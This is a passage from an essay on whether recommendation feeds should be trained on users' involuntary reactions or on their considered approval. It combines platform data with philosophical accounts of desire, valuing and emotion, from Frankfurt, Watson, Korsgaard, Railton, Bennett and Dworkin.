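The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes users' choices in settings and controls as the most accurate evidence of what they value in the long term, when platforms have that evidence. On most platforms, though, no more than a few percent of users use any control except the follow button. Making controls easier to find can increase their use, and one platform increased it tenfold.

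People who leave a setting unchanged aren't necessarily content with it. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Many people apparently keep the default, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they would choose.

Even rare complaints can be useful if a system generalizes from them. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X raised its penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. But it also raised the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent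 of about 86 likes to 79.

The woman could write an instruction asking for stand-up comedy but nothing that humiliates strangers. Unlike a laugh or a button press, the instruction describes what she approves of. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought generative AI might make such requests workable, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. The system would also need enough information about each clip to check it against her request.

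Designers would still have to decide how strongly her instruction affects the ranking. They could use it as a filter that removes every matching clip, or add it to the sum as another weighted term. In the earlier example, with watch time weighted at 0.02 per second, an instruction that took 0.1 off the joke's score would still leave the joke ranked first.

### When people avoid what they ask for

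Engineers have good reasons to keep using behavior as a signal. It covers everyone, including the majority who ignore surveys and settings. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments at several platforms, people with feeds ranked by predicted engagement came back more than people with chronological feeds. When researchers gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the standard feeds also used quality measures and other signals. They also don't show how a feed built on stated preferences would compare.

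Companies don't always defer to stated approval either. YouTube says some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend those videos.

Stated preferences can also be aspirational. Anwar and colleagues tell how one of them joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by mail, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of almost four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. A feed that took such requests literally could fill up with worthy items that nobody opens, while its users went off to do something less worthwhile. (The author did eventually watch the film, on a 15-hour flight.)

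Their solution is to recommend whatever will do the user the most good once they take her likely choice into account. If P is the chance that she picks an item, the expected benefit is:

benefit = P × value of the item + (1 − P) × value of what she would do instead

Suppose a demanding documentary is worth 10 to her but she would pick it only 10% of the time. A popular science show is worth 6 and has a 60% chance, and a cat video is worth 3 and has a 90% chance. The best recommendation depends on her alternative:

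| Recommendation | Alternative worth 1 (doomscrolling) | Alternative worth 8 (studying) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Popular science show | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Cat video | 2.8 | 3.5 |

If she would otherwise be doomscrolling, the science show is the best recommendation, and even the cat video is better than the documentary. If she should be studying, the documentary is best, mainly because she will probably turn it down and go back to her books.

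In simulations, this method gave users more value than ranking by either clicks or ratings. Anwar and colleagues also tried it on real film ratings, but had to simulate which films people would have picked. They have not tested it on a live feed. The method estimates temptation by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterward, on the assumption that ratings reflect lasting value more than choices do. It also needs an estimate of how worthwhile the user's alternatives are, which they suggest getting from a brief survey.

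## Where the authority of deliberate approval comes from

A company that lets survey answers override watch time assumes that a person's approval has an authority her other behavior lacks. But answering a survey is behavior too, and the answer may be hasty or polite. Philosophers have offered several explanations of why considered approval should take priority. They disagree about what counts as considered approval, and so about what the woman with the phone would have to think or say before her objection to cruel jokes took priority over her laugh.

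### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) compares three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this preference a second-order volition. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may scheme cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

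All three men take the drug, so a system that logged only consumption would record the same preference for each. Similarly, the woman who stayed on the clip for forty seconds may wish that such clips didn't hold her attention, may be glad that they do, or may never have thought about it. Her remark to her friend suggests the first but doesn't quite establish it, because she said which clips she wants to see without saying which of her desires she wants to act on.

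A person can also want to have a reaction without wanting what it normally leads to. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, a comedy writer might be glad to find herself laughing at a cruel joke because she wants to know how it works, but still not want a feed full of cruel jokes.

Frankfurt sets few requirements for second-order volitions. They need not be moral, people can form them on a whim, and some people act in line with them without any forethought. His account explains how a desire can be more fully a person's own, but it explains less well why anyone else should defer to that desire.

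It is also unclear where these volitions come from, but a desire that can correct a craving apparently needs a source other than first-order desires. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) considers the suggestion that the unwilling addict wants to lose his craving for heroin because it damages his health. By the same reasoning, he should have an even stronger wish to lose his desire for health, because it gets in the way of heroin, which he wants more. If higher-order desires merely served first-order ones, the addict's strongest craving would prevail at every level.

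### Valuing and wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, locates that other source in judgments about what is worth doing. His examples include a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they desire, but they desire it more strongly than they value it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment," define a good and defensible life.

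The difference between these two kinds of conflict matters to anyone designing a filter. If the woman is like the squash player and sees nothing worthwhile in laughing at the stranger, a filter that removes every such clip takes away nothing she values. If she thinks dark comedy has some value, but less than how strongly it attracts her would suggest, the filter takes away something she would miss, and she might prefer to see such clips less often. Her laugh could be the same in both cases, so the friend would have to ask her why she doesn't want more.

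It also matters when a person is asked for her approval. Watson points out that a desire can temporarily affect what a person calls good, so that she disagrees with what she thought before and will think afterward. A woman who is still laughing at a clip might press a button for more like it and regret it an hour later. This counts against giving full authority to a button that an app displays beside the video.

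Reactions can still be part of what people value. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and Watson thinks that someone who lived on bland nutritional capsules and never felt hunger would have lost something worth having. Similarly, a comedy fan wants shows that make her laugh, and a feed of admirable programs that never made her laugh would fail by her own standards. Her laughter is good evidence that the feed is working, because she has decided that she wants it to make her laugh.

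Watson's account doesn't favor every statement over every reaction either. Someone brought up to think that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about it after concluding that his marriage isn't worth saving. For Watson, an aversion that rests only on upbringing is as independent of the person's judgment as hunger is, even if he expresses it in moral language. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith draws a related distinction between recognizing a norm and embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires answering a third-person letter in the third person, and not care. When the friend asked about the clip, the woman may only have been reporting that decent people don't enjoy such things. If so, the designers can't yet infer what she values from her answer.

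Watson holds that desires are "mute on the question of what is good." *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good* defends an older view, that to desire something is to be in a state in which it seems good. The pull of the clip would then include a kind of appraisal. But a thing can seem good to a person who judges that it isn't, just as a stick half in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. So even on this view, the pull is subject to her judgment.

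### Stepping back from an impulse

Korsgaard's 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (2024), begin with the human ability to notice an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. On her account, an animal acts on its desires, but a person who is reflecting has to decide first whether to endorse them. To call a desire a reason is to say that it survives this scrutiny.

Korsgaard takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler a distinction between power and authority. Reflection has limited power, since people often do what they have decided against. But when they do, they feel guilt or regret, and she takes this as a sign that "the acting self concedes to the thinking self its right to government." In the feed, the forty seconds show that the clip had some power over the woman, but not that she thought it had any right to her time. An app that plays each clip automatically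 gives her little opportunity to consider whether it did.

According to Korsgaard, a person tests an impulse by asking whether she could make it a law for herself to act in this way for this purpose, given her practical identity. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion. If the woman thinks of herself as someone who doesn't enjoy other people's humiliation, she has to reject watching the clip for the sake of the laugh. Someone who values herself under a different description might accept it. Korsgaard limits this relativism by arguing that the more particular identities depend on valuing oneself as a human being.

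Unpleasant reactions are subject to the same scrutiny as pleasant ones. Korsgaard gives the example of a lawyer who finds a late client's most recent will, which leaves his money to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. The lawyer is tempted to destroy the will, though the thought disgusts her. She accepts Hume's theory that such disgust reflects the usual effects of injustice, and she is sure that this particular act would do only good. The disgust may stop her, but she doesn't regard it as a reason to stop. Korsgaard is criticizing Hume's theory, not recommending that lawyers destroy wills. The example also applies to the proposal to count a wince as an objection. A wince may be a sensible cue to pause and ask, but it doesn't have authority just because it is negative.

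Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could remain a passive observer. A person might notice herself laughing at a clip, find that mildly interesting and swipe to the next one, without endorsing or rejecting the clip. People may well respond this way to most of what they see in a feed, and when they do, designers have no approval to defer to.

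### What she would want if she knew more

Other philosophers appeal to the attitudes people would have in better conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, first published in 1989) defines values as the things people would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when people have imagined the thing as fully as possible. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*).

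By this standard, the woman would have to imagine vividly what it is like to see such clips every evening, and perhaps what it is like to be the stranger in them. If she then wanted to want the clips, they would count as valuable for her, whatever she says now. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently.

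Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) uses full information, rather than imagination, to determine what is in a person's interest. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so those are in Lonnie's interest even though he has no desire for them.

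An informed version of the woman would know how the clips affect her mood and how she treats people. That version might want the actual woman to avoid them, or might conclude that the occasional cruel joke does her no harm. Railton's standard can therefore overrule her statement as well as her laugh.

Not everyone thinks that a person's good depends on idealized or higher-order desires. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in the behavioral sense, or being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that the second kind of wanting is what matters to welfare. If the clip genuinely attracted the woman, it may have done her some good despite her disapproval. But how much good it did her is a separate question from whether she approved of it.

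### What a reflex lacks

Deliberate approval includes a description of what is being approved, which a laugh lacks. Korsgaard makes a similar point about actions with an example from Plato. Refusing to return your weapon because I want it for myself is wrong, but refusing because you have gone mad and may hurt someone is right. The act is the same in both cases, so a record of the act alone leaves out what the person was prepared to endorse.

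Approval also depends on reasons. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes judgment-sensitive attitudes, which a rational person has when she judges that there is sufficient reason for them and gives up when she judges that there isn't. Belief and intention are examples, but hunger is not. It makes sense to ask a woman to justify her belief that a shop is open, but not to justify being hungry. On Pamela Hieronymi's account, someone who believes that the shop is open has settled the question of whether it is, so other people can ask her to defend her answer, and she can take it back.

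Nobody can defend or take back a widened pupil. Many emotions, though, partly pass Scanlon's test, and he counts fear, anger and admiration as judgment-sensitive. A man's fear of a dog usually fades when he sees that it is chained, and amusement can vanish when a listener realizes that she misheard the punch line. But these attitudes sometimes persist against the person's own judgment, as with the many nervous passengers who sincerely believe that flying is safe.

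So the woman's laugh shouldn't be dismissed as a twitch, because it may express an appraisal. But to be amused is only to appraise something as funny. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that it can be wrong to laugh at a funny joke, and that this doesn't make the joke any less funny. Designers who treat the woman's laugh as approval are therefore using a judgment about whether something is funny as a judgment about whether it is acceptable.

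### Why the last desire should win

The best-known objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is just another desire. Watson argues that adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders." A person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his first-order ones. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to give it authority, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end.

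Frankfurt anticipated this. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want this. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question remains. Watson finds this reply arbitrary if it only means that the man refuses to go any higher. If the commitment itself is what matters, he argues, the levels are unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

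Watson thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, without considering their own desires. They can question any of their values, but only from the standpoint of other values they still hold, so someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint from which to judge. Korsgaard thinks that reflection ends when a person reaches a principle she can't violate without ceasing, in her own eyes, to be who she is. Neither reply gives approval a foundation outside the person. Korsgaard reports an argument from the philosopher Francis Hutcheson that no such foundation is possible, because nobody can step outside every point of view from which things are good or bad and still ask whether something is good.

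A skeptic might also ask why the woman's disapproval should outrank her laugh, since her history produced both. Her upbringing and the company she keeps, for example, helped shape her disapproval.

An attitude's authority depends on whether it would change in response to relevant reasons, not on whether it has a cause. A traveler's belief that a train leaves at six is more reliable if a timetable caused it, and the traveler would reconsider on noticing that the timetable was two years old. Similarly, the woman might withdraw her disapproval if her friend told her that the "stranger" had written the joke himself. Her laugh couldn't respond to such information because it was over before she could consider it.

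This reply shows that considered approval can be corrected, but the approval may still be wrong. Sometimes the reaction seems wiser than the judgment it contradicts. But a person who notices the conflict can treat the reaction as one reason to revise her judgment, and she can explain and defend the revised judgment too.

### Approval shaped by deprivation or manipulation

Some causes are more troubling because they also shape the standards a person uses when she reflects. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when someone has come to want less because less is all she can get. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, from the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Sen doubts that the widows were healthier and thinks they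 had learned to accept bad health as normal. If asked to reflect carefully, they might have given the same answer.

Manipulation raises the same difficulty. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes that this objection applies to his own account as well as Frankfurt's.

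Frankfurt largely accepts the consequence. He holds that if somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch at the same moment may both be fully responsible for turning on a light. But this shared responsibility doesn't entitle the person who caused the addiction to cite the addict's contentment as permission to keep supplying him. Likewise, a company whose feed had taught the woman to approve of cruelty couldn't cite her approval as independent support for the feed.

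In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman proposes testing an attitude by asking whether the person who holds it would feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. A widow who had always put up with exhaustion might well stop accepting it if she learned that doctors could treat it. The test can fail, because sufficiently thorough conditioning would also stop its victim from objecting to the conditioning. It helps to give people real alternatives and see whether their preferences change. This might show whether a user is content with a setting or has simply never seen another.

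Adaptive preferences weaken the authority of stated approval, but they don't give that authority to involuntary reactions, because deprivation and habit affect what people smile at as well as what they say. The remedies for adaptive preferences all involve more information, better options or further reflection, and a person has to use her judgment to benefit from any of them.

### Who decides what she would endorse

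Nobody has full information, so someone has to estimate what a person would want if she had it. Isaiah Berlin warns in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what people say and coerce them on behalf of those selves. On a smaller scale, a company with a model of the woman's informed preferences could decide that she would endorse the clips if she understood comedy better, and keep showing them after she has asked it to stop. The company profits from her attention, so it has a motive to reach that conclusion.

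Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that full information might change someone so much that her verdict would no longer have clear authority over the person she is now. A woman who had vividly experienced every kind of life might be numb to cruelty or bored by gardening. Railton's formula reduces the problem by relying on what the informed self would want for the uninformed one, but it doesn't explain why the actual woman must accept the advice.

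The best reply is that Railton's theory concerns what is good for a person, and it can be true without giving anyone the right to impose that good on her. Lonnie's friend may know that he needs clear fluids, but the friend should tell him so rather than secretly swap his drink. Similarly, a feed could show the woman that she watched thirty such clips last month and rated most of them poorly, and give her the option to see fewer. If the prediction about her informed preferences is right, this information should bring her actual preferences closer to them.

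A designer who defers to a user's actual answer will sometimes let her choose something she later regrets, even though the designer could have prevented it. Many users also never give an answer, and a feed still has to show them something. For these users, predicting what they would approve of is a more defensible default than predicting what would make them laugh, provided they can easily overrule the prediction.

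### Six targets for an AI system

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things designers might try to align an AI system with. The right-hand column of the table shows how each applies to the woman.

| Target | What the system tries to do | What the feed would do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Change nothing, since she spoke only to a friend |
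| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | If she asked for "no mean jokes," also drop cruel pranks |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior suggests she prefers | Show more such clips, because she watched for forty seconds |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Estimate what she would want after learning how the clips affect her |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Show the clips only if they do her good |
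| Values | What is morally right, as the individual or society defines it | Also consider the stranger whom the joke humiliates |

Involuntary reactions are not on the list. Revealed preferences come closest, but the assumption behind them is that people choose what they want, and the woman didn't choose to laugh. Even someone who thinks behavior is the best guide to preference therefore needs a further argument for training a feed on her laughter.

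Gabriel finds problems with every target. A system that follows instructions too literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Preferences can harm the person or others, and people may have adapted them to bad circumstances. Values avoid some of these problems, but people disagree about them. He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. AI companies have since taken up the phrase "endorse on reflection." His version requires endorsement by a whole society, so one user's approval, however well considered, wouldn't be enough to justify a feed that affects other people.

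Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), objecting to the use of preferences, whether revealed or informed, as the basis of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking of options leaves out much of that information. Some values may also be impossible to weigh on a single scale, so a person may have no complete ranking to discover. A reward model that gives the clip one score can't represent the woman's view that it was both clever and cruel, or that she minds the cruelty more in some moods than in others.

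They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. Korsgaard observes that ordinary roles already work like this. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" needs no "ought," because the norm is part of the role. The role of a recommender is less settled, but it might resemble a librarian's. A good librarian notices which books make a reader laugh and uses this to suggest others. She also stops suggesting a kind of book when the reader asks, and she doesn't need a theory of the reader's true preferences to know she should.

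Even with norms of this kind, people would still dispute who has to agree. The woman and the company obviously do. But the stranger in the clip is also affected, and the woman could not agree on his behalf, either by laughing or by giving her considered approval.

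## The case for trusting reactions over stated judgments

Philosophers who prioritize considered judgment often choose examples in which reflection improves on impulse, such as the unwilling addict or the squash player who wants to hit his opponent. In other cases, a person's considered judgment is terrible, and an unreasoned reaction stops him from acting on it. These cases are the best support for the view that the woman's laugh might be a better guide than what she told her friend.

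### Huckleberry Finn

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery and will soon be legally free. Huck has never questioned slavery, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He sets off for shore in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, so he says the man is white and blames his own weakness.

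Bennett (1974) points out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that all the reasons Huck considers favor turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it. Watching him falter would have brought an observer closer to the right answer than asking for his considered opinion, which was wrong.

Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals that they had carried out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows." Himmler believed duty required him to bear the horror of the killings. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a divided mind. If the physician was right, Himmler's nausea was a sounder response to the killings than his principles.

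Even so, Bennett refuses to give his own sympathies a "blank cheque." He describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her sympathy, she might do him a serious wrong. Principles also help people behave decently when they are too angry or depressed to feel much sympathy. Bennett recommends using feelings to test principles, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War turned him against the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Owen came away with a new conviction that he could state and defend.

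In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives more credit to Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in. On her reading, Huck has spent enough time with Jim to perceive that Jim is a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. His reluctance comes from that perception, so he acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, which means acting against one's own best judgment when the action is right and the judgment is wrong.

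She praises Huck only because he acted for a reason. Had he been moved by a primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favor animals with big eyes, he would deserve no credit. We credit him because Jim's humanity is an excellent reason not to betray Jim, and Huck's reaction gets its authority from that reason. A sensor on his wrist might have recorded the same racing pulse if the primitive mechanism had moved him, so an observer who didn't know his reason couldn't tell whether to trust the pulse.

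Arpaly also mentions people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Their reactions are worse than their opinions. The woman with the phone seems closer to them than to Huck, since her stated view, not her reaction, takes the humiliated stranger's side. A general policy of trusting reactions over judgments would judge Huck correctly but not these people.

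### Feelings we answer for

A defender of trusting reactions could say that the laugh is the woman's own, whatever she thinks of it. Adams (1985) argues for something close to this in *Involuntary Sins*. People can't choose to be angry or grateful the way they choose to sit or stand, but he thinks they can still deserve blame for unjust anger or ingratitude. Someone who discovers that she resents a person who made sacrifices for her has found a fault in herself.

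Adams doesn't wish people had more control over their feelings, because "our impulses are often better than our principles." He compares a healthy mind to a government with divided powers, where other branches can take positions the chief executive dislikes. He thinks people would easily become fanatics without this internal dissent.

He doesn't hold people responsible for every involuntary state. His tentative test is whether the person is responding to information rich enough to give them a fairly adequate ethical understanding of what the state is about. Simple hunger fails this test, and a pupil widening in dim light isn't a state of mind. People can deserve blame for a grimace, but only because of the attitude behind it. The woman's amusement probably passes, since she could see that the joke was at a stranger's expense, and her friend could fairly ask how she found it funny.

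A person can be responsible for a feeling without approving of it. Adams's main example of taking responsibility is repentance, in which someone recognizes a bad attitude as her own and rejects it. She could not do both if recognizing an attitude as her own meant endorsing it.

Some philosophers go further than Adams and hold that what people do without endorsing it can reveal who they really are. That view would support treating the woman's laugh as her honest opinion. But *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves. The woman's amusement and her objection are both facts about her, so her friend doesn't have to decide which reflects the real her before choosing what to send her next.

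### Emotions as perceptions of value

Another argument compares emotions to perceptions. Just as sight presents a dog as brown, fear presents it as dangerous, and a person can take in the danger before she has formed any opinion about the dog. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, argues that emotions can correct poor judgment because they don't always follow it. A woman might feel uneasy around a charming colleague for weeks before she works out that he has been taking credit for her ideas. If her unease had vanished once she judged him friendly, she would have learned nothing from it.

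Emotions can also persist when the judgment against them is correct. Jones's example is anger that lingers after a person realizes it was based on a mistake. In a chapter of *Philosophy and the Emotions* (Hatzimoysis, 2003), D'Arms and Jacobson call such emotions recalcitrant. Their main example is the nervous passenger who knows that flying is safe and doesn't worry when friends fly.

D'Arms and Jacobson explain this by proposing that people have two ways of evaluating things, one emotional and one that uses language and concepts. Fear, anger and disgust evolved to deal with recurring problems, and the most common phobias concern things that threatened our ancestors, such as snakes and heights. Like vision, these emotions are partly independent of what a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone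 who has just measured them.

If this explanation is right, the persistence of a reaction isn't evidence that it is correct. It may only show that the reaction doesn't respond to what the person has learned. If so, she should trust the ruler over her eyes. *Navigating recalcitrant emotions* describes an objection to the comparison with sight, which is that seeing the lines as unequal isn't a fault, but fearing a rollercoaster that one judges to be safe seems to be. This objection doesn't support trusting reactions, because it treats the stubborn emotion as what needs correcting.

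D'Arms and Jacobson also discuss an academic whose department denies her tenure. At first she resents the committee for wronging her, but years later she decides that its decision was fair. D'Arms and Jacobson think she may well still be angry but will no longer resent the committee, because resentment includes the belief that it wronged her. Emotions that don't depend on any particular belief, such as anger and fear, therefore survive a change of mind best. Their independence from belief also makes them less informative, since a camera that detected her anger would not show what her complaint was, or whether she still had one.

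Reactions have a better claim to authority over whether something is funny. In their later work, D'Arms and Jacobson argue that any explanation of what "funny" means has to mention amusement. On their view, a joke is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it, and people can't settle whether amusement is fitting by consulting a definition. *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (Berker, 2025) challenges the claim that explaining what makes amusement fitting requires referring to people's responses. But even if D'Arms and Jacobson are right, the woman never denied that the joke was funny.

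D'Arms and Jacobson also try to say which emotions deserve to be taken seriously. According to Olson's 2023 review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, they look for human concerns that are "deep" (impossible to remove, or removable only with great sacrifice) and "wide" (reflected in many other commitments). Olson objects that hostility to outsiders could meet both criteria. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some common human tendencies, but then deciding which reactions to trust depends on reflection.

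### Repugnance and its targets

In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* for a ban on human cloning, partly because the idea revolts people. In a passage that *How Wise Is Repugnance?* quotes, he asks whether anyone can give a fully adequate argument for the horror people feel at incest or at eating human flesh. He doesn't think the lack of such an argument makes the horror suspect, and he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom."

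This argument has some merit, because most people are more certain that father-daughter incest is wrong than they are of any theory that explains why, and they would sooner give up the theory. But Kass's list also includes rape and murder, and the harm to the victim is a perfectly good argument against those.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argues that disgust is mainly about contamination, and that powerful groups have repeatedly projected it onto people they wanted to keep at a distance, including Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes. Many white Americans were once sincerely revolted by marriage between black and white people. Nussbaum prefers indignation as a basis for law because it concerns a harm or wrong that the indignant person can describe, and other people can check whether it happened.

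Kass concedes, as Commonweal reports, that repugnance alone is "not an argument." If he replied to Nussbaum that some disgust is prejudice and some is wisdom, he would need something besides the strength of the feeling to tell the two apart, because the people who objected to interracial marriage presumably felt just as sure as he does.

### Whether the emotion is apt

Designers who read emotions from faces have the same problem. Dale and Gubka argue in *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice* that even if software could identify emotions accurately, it wouldn't show whether an emotion is apt. An emotion is apt only if it evaluates its object correctly and the person has evidence that justifies it.

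Dale and Gubka imagine software that correctly reports that a job applicant is angry. The interviewer concludes that she would be hard to work with and rejects her. But she was angry because the interviewer had made a disparaging remark about people like her. Her anger was apt, and Dale and Gubka think the interviewer wrongs her by treating it as a defect, even apart from the lost job. The example is plausible, since the company HireVue used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. HireVue says it stopped because the faces added little to an analysis of what people said.

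An engineer could give the software a transcript, so that it could assess the remark as well as the anger. The software might then correctly conclude that the applicant had good reason to be angry. But it would base that conclusion on what the interviewer said, and would have used the angry face only to find the relevant moment. It could have classified the remark as offensive even if the applicant had stayed calm.

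Better emotion recognition also carries social risks. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, disputes the assumption that social life would improve if technology made people's feelings more transparent.

### Adding up the moments

So far, the reactions have been evidence of something else, such as Jim's humanity or an interviewer's rudeness. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can argue more directly. If a smile accurately indicates pleasure, a system that counts smiles is measuring what matters, and the person's opinion about it is irrelevant.

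The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed a version of this idea. He used "experienced utility" for how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening, and contrasted it with the utility that economists infer from choices. If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at time t, the value of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T is the total over all its moments:

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

People don't always choose the experience with the least total pain. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one.

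Kahneman argues that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If the pain is 8 out of 10 during the first minute, then averages 6 over an extra half minute and finishes at 5, people would remember the longer episode as about 6.5 and the first minute alone as 8, even though the longer episode included more pain.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
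|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 480 | 660 |
| Average of worst moment and end | 8 | 6.5 |

The long trial includes all the pain of the short one and more, but leaves a better memory. Most participants chose the long one, even though they had just been through both and had no reason to lie. This result is among the best evidence against relying on what people say they want.

However, Kahneman's team measured how much the cold water hurt by having participants report their discomfort during each trial, using their other hand to adjust a control. The experiment shows that people can be bad at summarizing an experience afterward, but it doesn't show that an involuntary signal is more accurate than a deliberate report. A designer applying this finding might ask people how they feel while they are using the feed as well as the next day.

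The deeper objection is that a good life involves more than good moments. The philosopher James Griffin cites Sigmund Freud, who was dying of cancer but refused drugs stronger than aspirin because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Anyone who only added up his pain would have sedated him. Kahneman also came to think that experienced utility wasn't enough, and in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he accepted that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want for themselves.

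A committed hedonist would say Freud made a mistake. But hedonism supports training a feed on laughter only if laughter is a good guide to the overall balance of pleasure and pain. If the cruel joke amused the woman for forty seconds and left her feeling grubby for an hour, the hedonist should oppose it too.

### Margo

Some people can no longer give the approval that the theories of endorsement require. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in 1991. She carried mystery novels around, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and in art class she painted much the same picture every time. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

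Dworkin imagines that Margo, while she was well, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in living a life that is good by one's own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form or revise critical ones, so her earlier ones still stand. He concludes that doctors should respect the document and let her die, even though she is enjoying her life.

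The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that the healthy Margo made this decision with very little information, because she couldn't have known what dementia would be like for her. Once she found out, she could no longer change her mind. Many people also care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. Dresser would give priority to the interests Margo has now, which her carers must judge partly from her behavior and apparent enjoyment.

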